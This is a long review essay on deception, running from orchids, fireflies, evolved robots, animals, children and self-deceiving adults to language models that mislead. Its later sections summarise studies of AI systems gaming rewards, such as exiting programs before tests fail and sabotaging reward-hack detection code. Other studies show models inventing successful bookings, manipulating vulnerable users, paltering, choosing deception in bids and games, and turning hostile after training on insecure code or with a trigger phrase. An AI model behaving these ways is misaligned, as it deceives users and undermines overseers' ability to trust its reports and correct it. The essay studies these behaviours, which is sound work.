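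These differences in scent accompany differences in gene activity. Two genes that probably help to place the double bond are highly active in *O. sphegodes* but barely active in most *O. exaltata* plants, and two related genes show the opposite pattern. Orchids probably produced alkenes before the deception evolved. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found at least traces of alkenes in 18 of the 20 orchid species they examined.

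A chemist could learn something about how a female bee smells by analysing the flower, so the flower encodes a fact about its victim. But nothing in the flower varies with what bees do. Its genes produce the matching scent because natural selection, an optimizer with no controller, favoured plants whose scent attracted more bees. If the bees' preferences changed, the flower would keep producing the old scent, and only later generations could adjust.

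### Playing dead and flashing back

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception, such as the shape of a stick insect, which the insect can't switch off. Conditioned deception responds to the surroundings, but instinct or learned habit is enough to explain it. In tactical deception, an animal acts in order to affect another's state of mind.

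An opossum collapses when a predator threatens it. This is a standard example of an instinct, but the opossum may not be imitating death. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, a recent review, argues that the parasympathetic nervous system, which slows the heart, causes the collapse, and that biologists should stop calling it death feigning.

What the predator believes is also unclear. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró set a low standard for a concept of death in *Death is common, so is understanding it* (2020). An animal must expect living things of some kind to behave in certain ways, notice when one no longer does, and class the change as permanent. A predator that merely loses interest in prey that has stopped moving doesn't meet this standard. An opossum could therefore escape by playing dead without either animal having a concept of death.

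*Photuris* fireflies respond more specifically to their victims. A male of another genus, *Photinus*, flashes as he flies, and a female of his species answers from a perch. *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965) was the first report of *Photuris* females mimicking these answers and eating the males that came. In some *Photuris* species, a female can change her answer to suit the kind of male that is flashing.

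The trick often fails. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of hunting females of one *Photuris* species in a Mexican forest. In 83 of them, the female exchanged signals with at least one male, but only nine observations ended in a capture. The males often hovered within a metre for several minutes without coming closer, whereas they fly directly to females of their own species. The females weren't marked, so the researchers may have counted some of them more than once.

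A female that adjusts her answer to suit the male must have an internal variable for his flash pattern. She also tracks where he is, since she turns her lantern towards him, switches it off before attacking and usually waits until he is within five centimetres. She does not need to track what he takes her to be. A rule that pairs each flash pattern with an answer would be enough, and natural selection could have produced that rule, as it produced the orchid's scent.

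### Robots that evolved to hide food

Biologists can only infer how the fireflies' rule evolved, but they can watch something similar evolve in robots from the start. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated groups of ten small robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the paper disc under each one. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Only eight robots could feed at once. Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see, and it lost no points for doing so.

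A robot's controller had ten inputs. Two registered contact with food or poison, and the other eight gave the amounts of red and blue light in each of four directions. Thirty weights connected these inputs to three outputs, two for the robot's tracks and one for its blue light. The light came on whenever

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ > 0,

where the x's are the inputs and the w's are the ten weights leading to the light.

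This is enough to hide food. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the red light around a robot contributes 0.3 to the sum and that the weight on the food input is −0.9. Away from the food, the sum is 0.3 and the light is on. When the robot reaches the food, the sum falls to −0.6 and the light goes off. After the robot leaves, the food input, whose gradual fading is the robot's only memory, shrinks by five per cent every 50 milliseconds, so the light comes back on after about a second.

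The weights started out random and never changed during a robot's life. After each generation, the researchers chose which robots would breed, then mixed and mutated their weights to make the next generation. They did this for 500 generations, in 20 separate runs for each version of the experiment. When groups consisted of identical robots and the best groups bred, the robots evolved to help each other. They signalled near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight.

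When researchers put unrelated robots in groups and bred the best individuals, the robots evolved to light up mostly when they were far from the food. In 17 of 20 runs, the other robots still tended to approach blue light. These groups found less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues call this a deceptive strategy. They suggest the attraction was left over from early generations, when robots flashed at random and most of the light came from the crowd around the food.

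Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this history generation by generation, using unrelated robots with 33 weights. They measured how much the blue light revealed about the food by

I = (H_max − H) / H_max,

where H is the entropy of the food's direction when the four directions are ranked by the amount of blue light in them. The index is 0 if the light reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals the direction exactly. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The index would have that value if, for example, the food lay in the brightest direction 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent.

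By then the light was drawing competitors to the food, so robots that stayed dark there did better. The information in the light fell sharply over the next 30 generations but never reached zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, robots became less attracted to it, so a robot that lit up near food lost less by doing so.

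Blue light still carried some information about food, so robots that approached it weren't simply making a mistake. It is therefore safer to say that the robots evolved to conceal food than that they evolved to mislead each other about it. Either way, a robot's controller had variables for touching food and for the light around it, but none for how another robot would respond, and the robot couldn't learn from what the others did. The value of going dark near food depended on the other robots' attraction to blue light, and the robots had adapted to that attraction only through selection.

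*After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal behaviour, concludes from the 2007 experiment that deception alone is a poor basis for comparing animals. It says researchers should instead compare how complex the deception is, or in how many contexts an animal can deceive.

### The baboon that screamed

Animals that learn can track how a victim responds. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not tracking what the owner believes.

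The primatologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne collected field reports of what they called tactical deception and published a first survey in 1988. They counted a case as deception when an animal benefited from using an ordinary act in a way that another animal was likely to misinterpret. In one well-known case, a young baboon came across an adult female digging up a root. He looked around and screamed, although she hadn't touched him. His mother, who outranked the other female, ran up and chased her away, and he ate the root.

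The baboon may have wanted his mother to think he was under attack, or he may have learned from experience that screaming got him food. Perhaps an adult with food had once threatened him, and when he screamed, his mother came and the adult left the food behind. A few such events could teach him to scream near any adult with food when his mother was within earshot. Whiten and Byrne recognised that this kind of learning could explain many of the reports. A single field observation can't rule it out, because the observer rarely knows the animal's history.

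Experiments can control for more. In 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues placed a dominant chimpanzee and a subordinate on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. One was in the open, and the other was behind a barrier where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates went for the hidden piece more often, but this preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent. In a second study, subordinates were more cautious when the dominant had watched someone hide the food than when it was replaced by a different dominant that hadn't watched.

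Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that a chimpanzee could do all this by reading behaviour. A chimpanzee that followed the rule "leave any food that this rival has faced" would make the same choices without any idea of what the rival sees or knows. The objection applies to every experiment in which the animal can observe where its rival is looking.

Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by giving apes different experiences of the same barrier. Up close, some apes found that they could see through it and others that they couldn't. The apes then watched a film of a person standing behind a similar barrier while somebody moved an object. Those that had found the barrier opaque tended to look towards the place where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule about the person's behaviour alone doesn't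 explain the difference. The study tested what apes expect of others, but not whether they use these expectations to deceive.

### Jays and ravens that guard their stores

Western scrub-jays bury food and dig it up later, and they steal from each other's stores. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let jays hide food either alone or while another jay watched. When the birds later recovered their food in private, those that had been watched moved much of it to new places, where the watcher had not seen them hide it. Jays that had never stolen from another bird did not do this, even if they had watched other jays hide food.

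The bird that had watched the jays hide food was absent when they moved it, so its presence can't have triggered the move. Joanna Dally, Emery and Clayton later found that jays also keep track of which bird watched them. When an earlier watcher was present again, the jays mainly moved the food that bird had seen them hide.

Elske van der Vaart and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2012. They built a simulated jay that forgot where some of its food was and became stressed when it failed to find food or had a dominant bird nearby. Stress made it hide more food. The simulated jay reproduced several of the experimental results without any information about what other birds knew.

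Their explanation predicts that stress makes jays hide more food, which James Thom and Clayton tested the following year. They confirmed that real jays move food that another bird has watched them hide, but found no evidence that stress makes them hide more. This counts against the stress model, but jays might still be following some other learned rule. In 2021, Piero Amodio, Clayton and colleagues found little evidence that a related species, the Eurasian jay, protects its stores by taking account of what another jay can see or wants to eat.

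In a 2016 experiment, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner tested ravens with no rival in view. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later they hid food while a loudspeaker next door played the sounds of another raven. They hid it hurriedly when the peephole was open, as they did when they could see a rival watching, but behaved as if they were alone when it was closed. They had never seen another raven use the peephole, and they could not see another raven's gaze during the test.

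The ravens probably had an internal variable for whether someone could see them. This is more than predicting a rival's next move but less than tracking a false belief. A bird that wanted to avoid theft but never deceived others could use the same variable, and none of these experiments is evidence that ravens or jays have a category for deceit.

### When children begin to lie

Psychologists often study children's lies by asking a child not to look at a toy and then leaving the child alone with it. In 2013, Angela Evans and Kang Lee tried this with 65 two- and three-year-olds, and 80 per cent looked. Most of the two-year-olds who had looked admitted it. Denials became more common with age, but most of the children who denied looking gave themselves away when the experimenter asked what the toy was.

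A denial can be a learned response, like the dog's whine, since "no" often keeps a child out of trouble. To keep up the lie, the child has to consider what someone who hadn't looked would know. Talwar and Lee reported in 2008 that children who understood that another person can hold a false belief were more likely to deny having looked. Children who kept up the lie when questioned tended to pass a harder test about what one person thinks another believes.

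A correlation like this could arise because older or brighter children are better at most tasks. Xiao Pan Ding, Henry Wellman and colleagues therefore ran a training experiment, published in 2015. They used a game in which a child hides a treat under one of two cups and keeps it if an adult looks under the empty one. They chose three-year-olds who kept pointing to the cup with the treat. Some then had several lessons about what people think and know, while others had lessons about physical quantities. The children who had learned about minds were much more likely to start pointing to the empty cup, and the effect lasted for over a month. Both groups had the same chance to learn by trial and error that pointing to the empty cup let them keep the treat, so trial and error alone can't explain the difference.

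These children had learned about beliefs, not about lying. Children take time to learn what the word "lie" means. Jean Piaget reported in 1932 that young children called swear words and honest mistakes lies, though later researchers found that four-year-olds could often tell a lie from a mistake if the questions were simple enough. A 2002 study by Talwar, Lee and colleagues found little relation between how well children judged what counts as a lie and whether they lied about the toy. Asking them to promise to tell the truth did reduce lying. On this evidence, understanding false beliefs makes children better liars, but they do not seem to need a clear concept of lying in order to lie.

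### Deceiving oneself first

Adults generally have the concept of lying but may not apply it to themselves. In 2011, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Someone who believes a false claim won't show a liar's nerves and doesn't have to keep two versions of the facts in mind. Others are likely to be more forgiving if they find out.

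Von Hippel and Trivers point out that people can be both the deceiver and the deceived without paradox, because they don't have to store the truth and then hide it. They can just stop looking at a convenient moment. A car salesman who never has a mechanic open the gearbox can sincerely say that he knows of nothing wrong with it.

In 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele published two experiments, with 688 people in all, that tested the idea. Participants took a difficult test, and half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, all participants privately estimated how well they had done. Those who expected to have to persuade someone were more overconfident. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident by luck, and these people were more persuasive.

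This is good evidence for both parts of the theory, at least where the facts are uncertain and the exaggeration is modest. It does not show that people can deceive themselves about things they plainly know. The participants who persuaded others with an inflated estimate weren't lying on the traditional account, since they believed what they said, but they still caused a false belief and benefited from it. Their own beliefs had shifted in response to the reward, so something in them registered that persuasion would be rewarded, but it need not have classified the result as deceit.

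### Cheating under another name

A person can also know the facts about an act and still describe it generously. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008 that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Their participants searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten, and some could exaggerate their scores without anyone finding out.

In one experiment, people whose answers the researchers checked solved 3.5 grids on average. Those who reported their own scores for cash claimed 6.2. Others, who were paid in plastic tokens that they exchanged for cash a few steps away, claimed 9.4. Mazar and colleagues concluded that taking a token is easier to describe as something other than stealing money. The experiment didn't measure how people described the act to themselves, so the tokens might have had their effect in another way, such as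 by making the money seem less real.

The theory also predicts that reminding people of moral standards will make excuses harder. In another of the experiments, people who could cheat claimed 4.2 grids on average if they had first tried to recall ten books they had read at school, but only 2.8 if they had tried to recall the Ten Commandments. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere, Ewout Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 4,600 people in 19 laboratories and did not reproduce this result. Those who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who had tried to recall books, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

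The replication didn't include the experiment with tokens, so people may still find it easier to cheat when it doesn't look like theft. But there is now no good evidence that a general moral reminder alone makes people notice they are cheating. A person given a list of commandments still has to recognize that rounding up a score falls under one of them.

### Knowing how to seem truthful

People may also know how to seem truthful without being able to explain it. In surveys, many people name the wrong signs when asked how to spot a liar. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested what people do instead. They gave each participant a true or invented story about an event in someone's life, along with the verdict of a program trained to tell the two apart. Participants had up to ten attempts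 to change the verdict by rewriting the story without changing its meaning, and they saw the new verdict after each attempt. Llama 3.3, an open language model, did the same task.

The researchers compared the rewritten stories with the originals on features that theories of lying consider important. Memories of real events are supposed to contain more sights, sounds, places and feelings, and fewer words about thinking. The table shows how often the rewriting worked and the average changes in a combined score for these features and in the percentage of words about thinking:

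| Writer and aim | Verdict changed | Combined score | Words about thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, making invented stories seem true | 53% | +0.81 | −0.91 |
| People, making true stories seem invented | 52% | −2.96 | +1.93 |
| Llama 3.3, making invented stories seem true | 91% | +2.26 | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3, making true stories seem invented | 4% | +2.57 | −2.32 |

People moved both features in the direction that suited their aim. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working model of deception that they can't put into words when asked. The claim that people have such a model has reasonable support, although participants could have learned some of it from the program's feedback. The program may also be poor at detecting lies in general. It correctly classified 78 per cent of stories like those it was trained on, but between 51 and 59 per cent of the statements in four other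 collections of true and deceptive statements.

The claim that people can't state what they know is based on the earlier surveys, and participants' answers in this study partly contradict it. When asked how they had done the task, 31 per cent of the successful participants said they had changed the details, compared with 12 per cent of the unsuccessful ones. All the participants had the concept of deception, because the instructions named it. The study is therefore evidence that people can't always explain how they make a story convincing, but it doesn't show that they fail to recognise what they are doing.

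Llama 3.3 made much the same changes whatever it was asked to do. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, the program judging the stories labelled 35 per cent of the invented ones as true. When they asked it to deceive, this rose to 54 per cent on its first attempt, so the instruction made a difference. But much of its success came from a style of writing that the program happened to label as true, and a liar with such a style can succeed without tracking which features of a story give a lie away.

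## Trained systems that mislead, and what naming the act changes

The researchers who tested Llama 3.3 told it to deceive, but a language model can also learn to mislead people from results alone, as the shop's program did. Developers reward models for answers that people approve of or act on, and a false answer sometimes gets as much reward as a true one, or more. It is harder to find out whether a model that learns this way keeps track of the truth while it misleads people.

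### Wrong answers that convince raters

Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training adjusts the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If raters miss certain mistakes, the reward model will miss them too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes models more accurate or only more convincing.

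In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote computer programs, and students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest of their official tests, because raters in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests of their own.

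After training, raters approved the models' output more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often raters accepted output that was wrong:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
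| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering models invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, some of it was irrelevant or made no sense, so raters noticed. Afterwards it was more convincing, and in one case it included made-up statistics. Programs also became harder to read after training, so raters relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 27 per cent of the official tests, compared with 58 per cent for the original model's program.

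The faulty reward seems to be responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

None of this requires the models to have been trying to mislead anyone. A program that passes two easy tests will probably also pass a rater's easy tests, even if nothing in the model represents the rater or the program's faults. The researchers compared the raters' judgements with the truth, but they did not measure what the models took to be true.

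### A chatbot that invents bookings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded models for getting a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one task, a chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

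The tool failed in all these conversations, so a chatbot that announced success whatever the tool returned would have received the same reward as one that read the error and lied about it. The task therefore does not distinguish between them.

Another task shows more about what the model tracked. Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up for encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice. It gave opposite advice to two users whose messages were almost identical but whose descriptions suggested different characters.

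The model must therefore have had an internal variable for the kind of user it was talking to. But like the *Photuris* firefly, it could mislead with a rule that pairs each kind of victim with a response, without representing what the victim believes.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour by having GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot learned from them. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped inventing bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which the reviewer was worse at recognising. Soares's argument predicts this kind of substitution, although here it came from trial and error rather than an abstract plan. The researchers also mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the therapist chatbot remained harmful, but it scored better on standard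 safety tests.

The researchers let the therapist chatbot write out its reasoning where the user couldn't see it, to learn how it would describe what it was doing. It rarely stated a harmful aim, and almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even while planning to manipulate the user. The chatbot had not written out any reasoning during training, so it can't have needed these written justifications to learn the behaviour. The justifications resemble the generous descriptions people are thought to give of their own cheating.

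A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence, because the model may stop mentioning a plan but still carry it out.

### Telling indifference from lying

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference in shopping assistants trained to satisfy customers.

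Each customer wanted a particular feature, such as a phone that supports 5G. The assistant had private information about the cheapest item, which showed that the item had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open. The table shows how often an assistant based on Llama 3 claimed that the item had the feature:

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
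|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These numbers alone might mean that training had confused the assistant about the items. The researchers therefore also put the matter to the assistant as a multiple-choice question, and used the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its belief. They compared this belief, p, with what it told the customer, y, which is 1 for a claim that something is true and 0 for a claim that it is false. Their index of indifference is

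BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose an assistant's beliefs that four phones support 5G are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it claims 5G for the first two only, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims 5G for the last two only, r is −1 and the index is again 0, but the negative sign means that the assistant says the opposite of what it believes. If it claims 5G for one phone from each pair, r is 0 and the index is 1, which means that its claims have no connection to its beliefs.

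Training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. This result is better evidence than the booking task because the index compares the model's statements with some measure of what it believes.

But the index is poor at detecting the most profitable kind of lie. It recognises lying only when claims go against beliefs in both directions, and no dishonest salesman would deny that a good phone has 5G. He would claim it for every phone, and so would a salesman who didn't care. The index can't tell these two salesmen apart. (If they really claimed it every time, the correlation would not even be defined.)

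After training, the assistant still claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the item had it than when it didn't. The results therefore don't fit complete indifference to the truth either, although the truth influenced its claims much less than before.

Training also made the assistant palter more, and each instance did more damage. On the study's scale of how well customers' choices served them, each instance lowered the score by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards. An assistant could learn to mislead with true statements simply by dropping the kinds of sentence that disappoint customers, so paltering may not require more knowledge than repeating a false statement, even though the speaker has to leave out the right facts. Paltering is also difficult to recognise. Another language model did most of the classifying, and it usually agreed with the majority of human judges,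 but those judges agreed only slightly with one another.

Asking models to reason before answering did not make them more honest, and several, including GPT-4o-mini, paltered more (misled with true statements). Asking a model to serve a company's interests as well as the customer's also increased paltering and unsupported claims.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write product descriptions, election statements and social media posts about the news. Twenty simulated readers compared two messages at a time, and the models learned from the message that most readers preferred. The instructions told the models to remain truthful. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original product details, biographies and articles. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged as misrepresentation or disinformation:

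| Model and task | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained to predict readers' thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Llama, sales | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Llama, elections | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama, social media | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's most dramatic result, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition for readers doesn't always reward falsehood.

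The last column shows the results of training to predict readers' thoughts, which amounts to learning a model of the audience. This training made the messages slightly more successful on average but had no consistent effect on how many were false. If misleading people depended on such a model, the training might be expected to produce many more falsehoods.

After training on winning sales messages, Qwen misrepresented products more often, but its messages beat the original model's only slightly more than half the time. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, where the source had "at least 78", which looks more like carelessness than a strategy. An invented claim that a watch case was made of soft silicone would more obviously help sell the watch. The check against the source counts both as false but doesn't show why the model wrote them. The gain in persuasiveness was not limited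 to simulated readers, since people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report a similar loss of accuracy in conversations about political issues between nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. Extra training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

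The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of ones it has good grounds for, so its falsehoods could be a by-product of persuasion rather than the means. Hackenburg and colleagues' latest paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), reports that AI systems beat champion debaters at changing minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such success does not by itself show whether a system misleads anyone.

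### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A language model can change its strategy without further training by editing its own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in 50 imaginary business scenarios. Each agent had private information about what it could deliver. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders wrote, and an auditor, who could compare their claims with the private information. After a round of bidding, the agent reflected on it and rewrote its instructions.

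The researchers call this evolution, but each agent made only one such revision. Before the revision, when the instructions didn't mention deception, between 84 and 94 per cent of single bids already contained a false claim, depending on the model. Afterwards, between 90 and 98 per cent did. The bigger change was in how often the agents won, with GPT-5's success rate rising from 6 to 48 per cent.

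Ying and colleagues also guided some revisions towards honesty and others towards deception. They conclude that deception is the dominant strategy, partly because it worked better in new scenarios. In nine of these, Gemini and Qwen won every contract with strategies developed under guidance towards deception, while Qwen won only 67 per cent with those developed under guidance towards honesty. But Gemini won all its contracts in the original test when guided towards honesty, so deception was not the only way to win. Agents guided towards honesty also still made false claims in about 40 per cent of their turns, so the comparison isn't really between honesty and deception.

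The agents' reflections are the most relevant part of the study. After the agents revised their instructions without any guidance, the researchers classified Gemini as choosing deception in 80 per cent of its turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. The reflections were more directly connected to behaviour than the therapist chatbot's justifications, because each agent used its reflections to rewrite the instructions it would follow. A written decision to deceive could therefore help cause later deception.

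The researchers also asked the agents to assess their own conduct. Agents whose revisions were unguided or guided towards honesty recognised every deception the auditor found. This suggests that they could label their own acts as deception, but being able to do so did not stop them from deceiving.

After guidance towards deception, Gemini identified only 67 per cent of its deceptions and Qwen 70 per cent, though neither classed an honest statement as deceptive. The agents tended to describe the deceptions they missed as legitimate business tactics. An agent can apparently deceive well without calling it deception. The agent may still have the label internally, because a written self-assessment can leave out something that the model represents.

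### Announcements that did not come true

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) varied whether the instructions permitted lying. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini played a game in which each had industry and an army, and all depended on one stock of natural resources. Each turn, a player could announce whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the players then did.

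When the instructions didn't mention permission to lie, 44 per cent of the announcements were false. When they said that players were allowed to lie, 65 per cent were false. Lying didn't break a rule in the first case either, because the instructions hadn't forbidden it.

It probably also overstates how much they lied. A player might sincerely announce an attack, then call it off after the target builds up an army, and the researchers would count the announcement as a lie. Changes of plan are less likely to explain the 21-point difference, because the game's rules were the same in both conditions. The players must have been able to connect the word "lie" in their instructions with their own announcements.

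Permission mainly affected one kind of false announcement, in which a player named one target and attacked another. Its share doubled from 17 to 34 per cent. Threats that players did not carry out increased less. Promises of peace followed by an attack remained rare, at 0.4 to 2 per cent of announcements. When players could see how truthful their neighbours had been, these broken promises became rarer still, but the overall rate of false announcements hardly changed.

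Other agents misled mostly through hedged or evasive statements and rarely told outright lies. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports this pattern in 1,100 text-only games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players without being voted out. Copies of Llama 3.2 played every role. The players deceived more under social pressure, but deceiving more was not reliably linked to winning. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the models were evasive because training rewards both factual accuracy and completing the task, and these goals compete. If so, the incentives in a particular game do not fully explain how a model misleads.

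### The same insecure code for a different reason

In the resource game, permission to lie led to more false announcements. But permission seems to have the opposite effect on what a model learns from training, where it can keep one kind of bad behaviour from leading to others.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the trained model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

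The researchers then kept the assistant's code the same but changed the users' requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a computer security class. A model trained on these examples still learned to write insecure code, but its answers to the other questions did not become hostile. The flawed code alone therefore can't have caused the wider change in the first model.

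### Permission to cheat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a similar result for *reward hacking*, which means getting a reward without doing the intended task. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat made a program exit before any test could fail, in a way that counted as a pass.

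Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways nobody had trained it to behave. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half the time its private reasoning contained a plan to give a misleading answer.

The researchers then repeated the training with an extra line in the instructions, saying that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A milder line, which said only that the job was to make the grading program report a pass, also worked. The researchers call this *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

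### Why the description affects what a model learns

A model needs to know a lot about programming to write a program with a hidden flaw, but it doesn't need to classify the program as a betrayal of the user. The classification matters when the model is trained on that program, because training also changes how it acts in other situations. Training may make the model more inclined to harm users in general if it treats the program as a way of harming users, but it doesn't teach that general lesson if the model treats the program as teaching material.

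A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose there is initially a 1 per cent chance that the assistant in the examples is malicious. A malicious assistant puts a flaw in 90 per cent of its programs, and a helpful one does so by mistake in 10 per cent. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by nine, so three flawed programs raise the odds from 1:99 to about 7:1.

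But if the user has asked for flawed code, a helpful assistant will supply it as readily as a malicious one. Each example then multiplies the odds by one, so they stay at 1 to 99 however many examples there are. Training doesn't calculate these odds, but it adjusts a model's weights to make the examples more probable. If the request already makes flawed code probable, there is less reason for training to change the assistant's general character.

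Daniel Tan and colleagues tested a harmless version of this idea in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained a model on Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters, with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English, still in capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so the model learned only the capitals as a general habit.

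Another possible explanation is that the model learns the bad behaviour in full but connects it to the instruction, so it doesn't appear when the instruction is absent. Betley and colleagues showed that such connections are possible. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase, and its hostile answers to other questions then appeared only with that phrase. If so, anyone who supplied the right words could still elicit the bad behaviour after inoculation. Both explanations could be partly true.

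The experiments also changed the facts of the situation, not just the name for the act. A teacher who asks for insecure code and gets it has not been deceived, and a programmer who games a test with the examiner's permission has not really cheated. The assistant's output was the same, but its effect on the user was different. The models were therefore sensitive to whether the act was wrong in its context. To isolate the effect of a label, researchers would have to change only the word for the act and keep the facts the same, including what the user knows and wants.

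Even with this limitation, the results extend the point about fining the shop's program. A category that helps a model generalize a lesson about honesty can also help it generalize one about dishonesty. The experiments show that the models are sensitive to context, since it affects what they learn, but it is still uncertain whether they classify each act as they perform it.

### Misleading conduct in deployed systems

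On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was so *sycophantic* (eager to agree and flatter) that users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting dangerous decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

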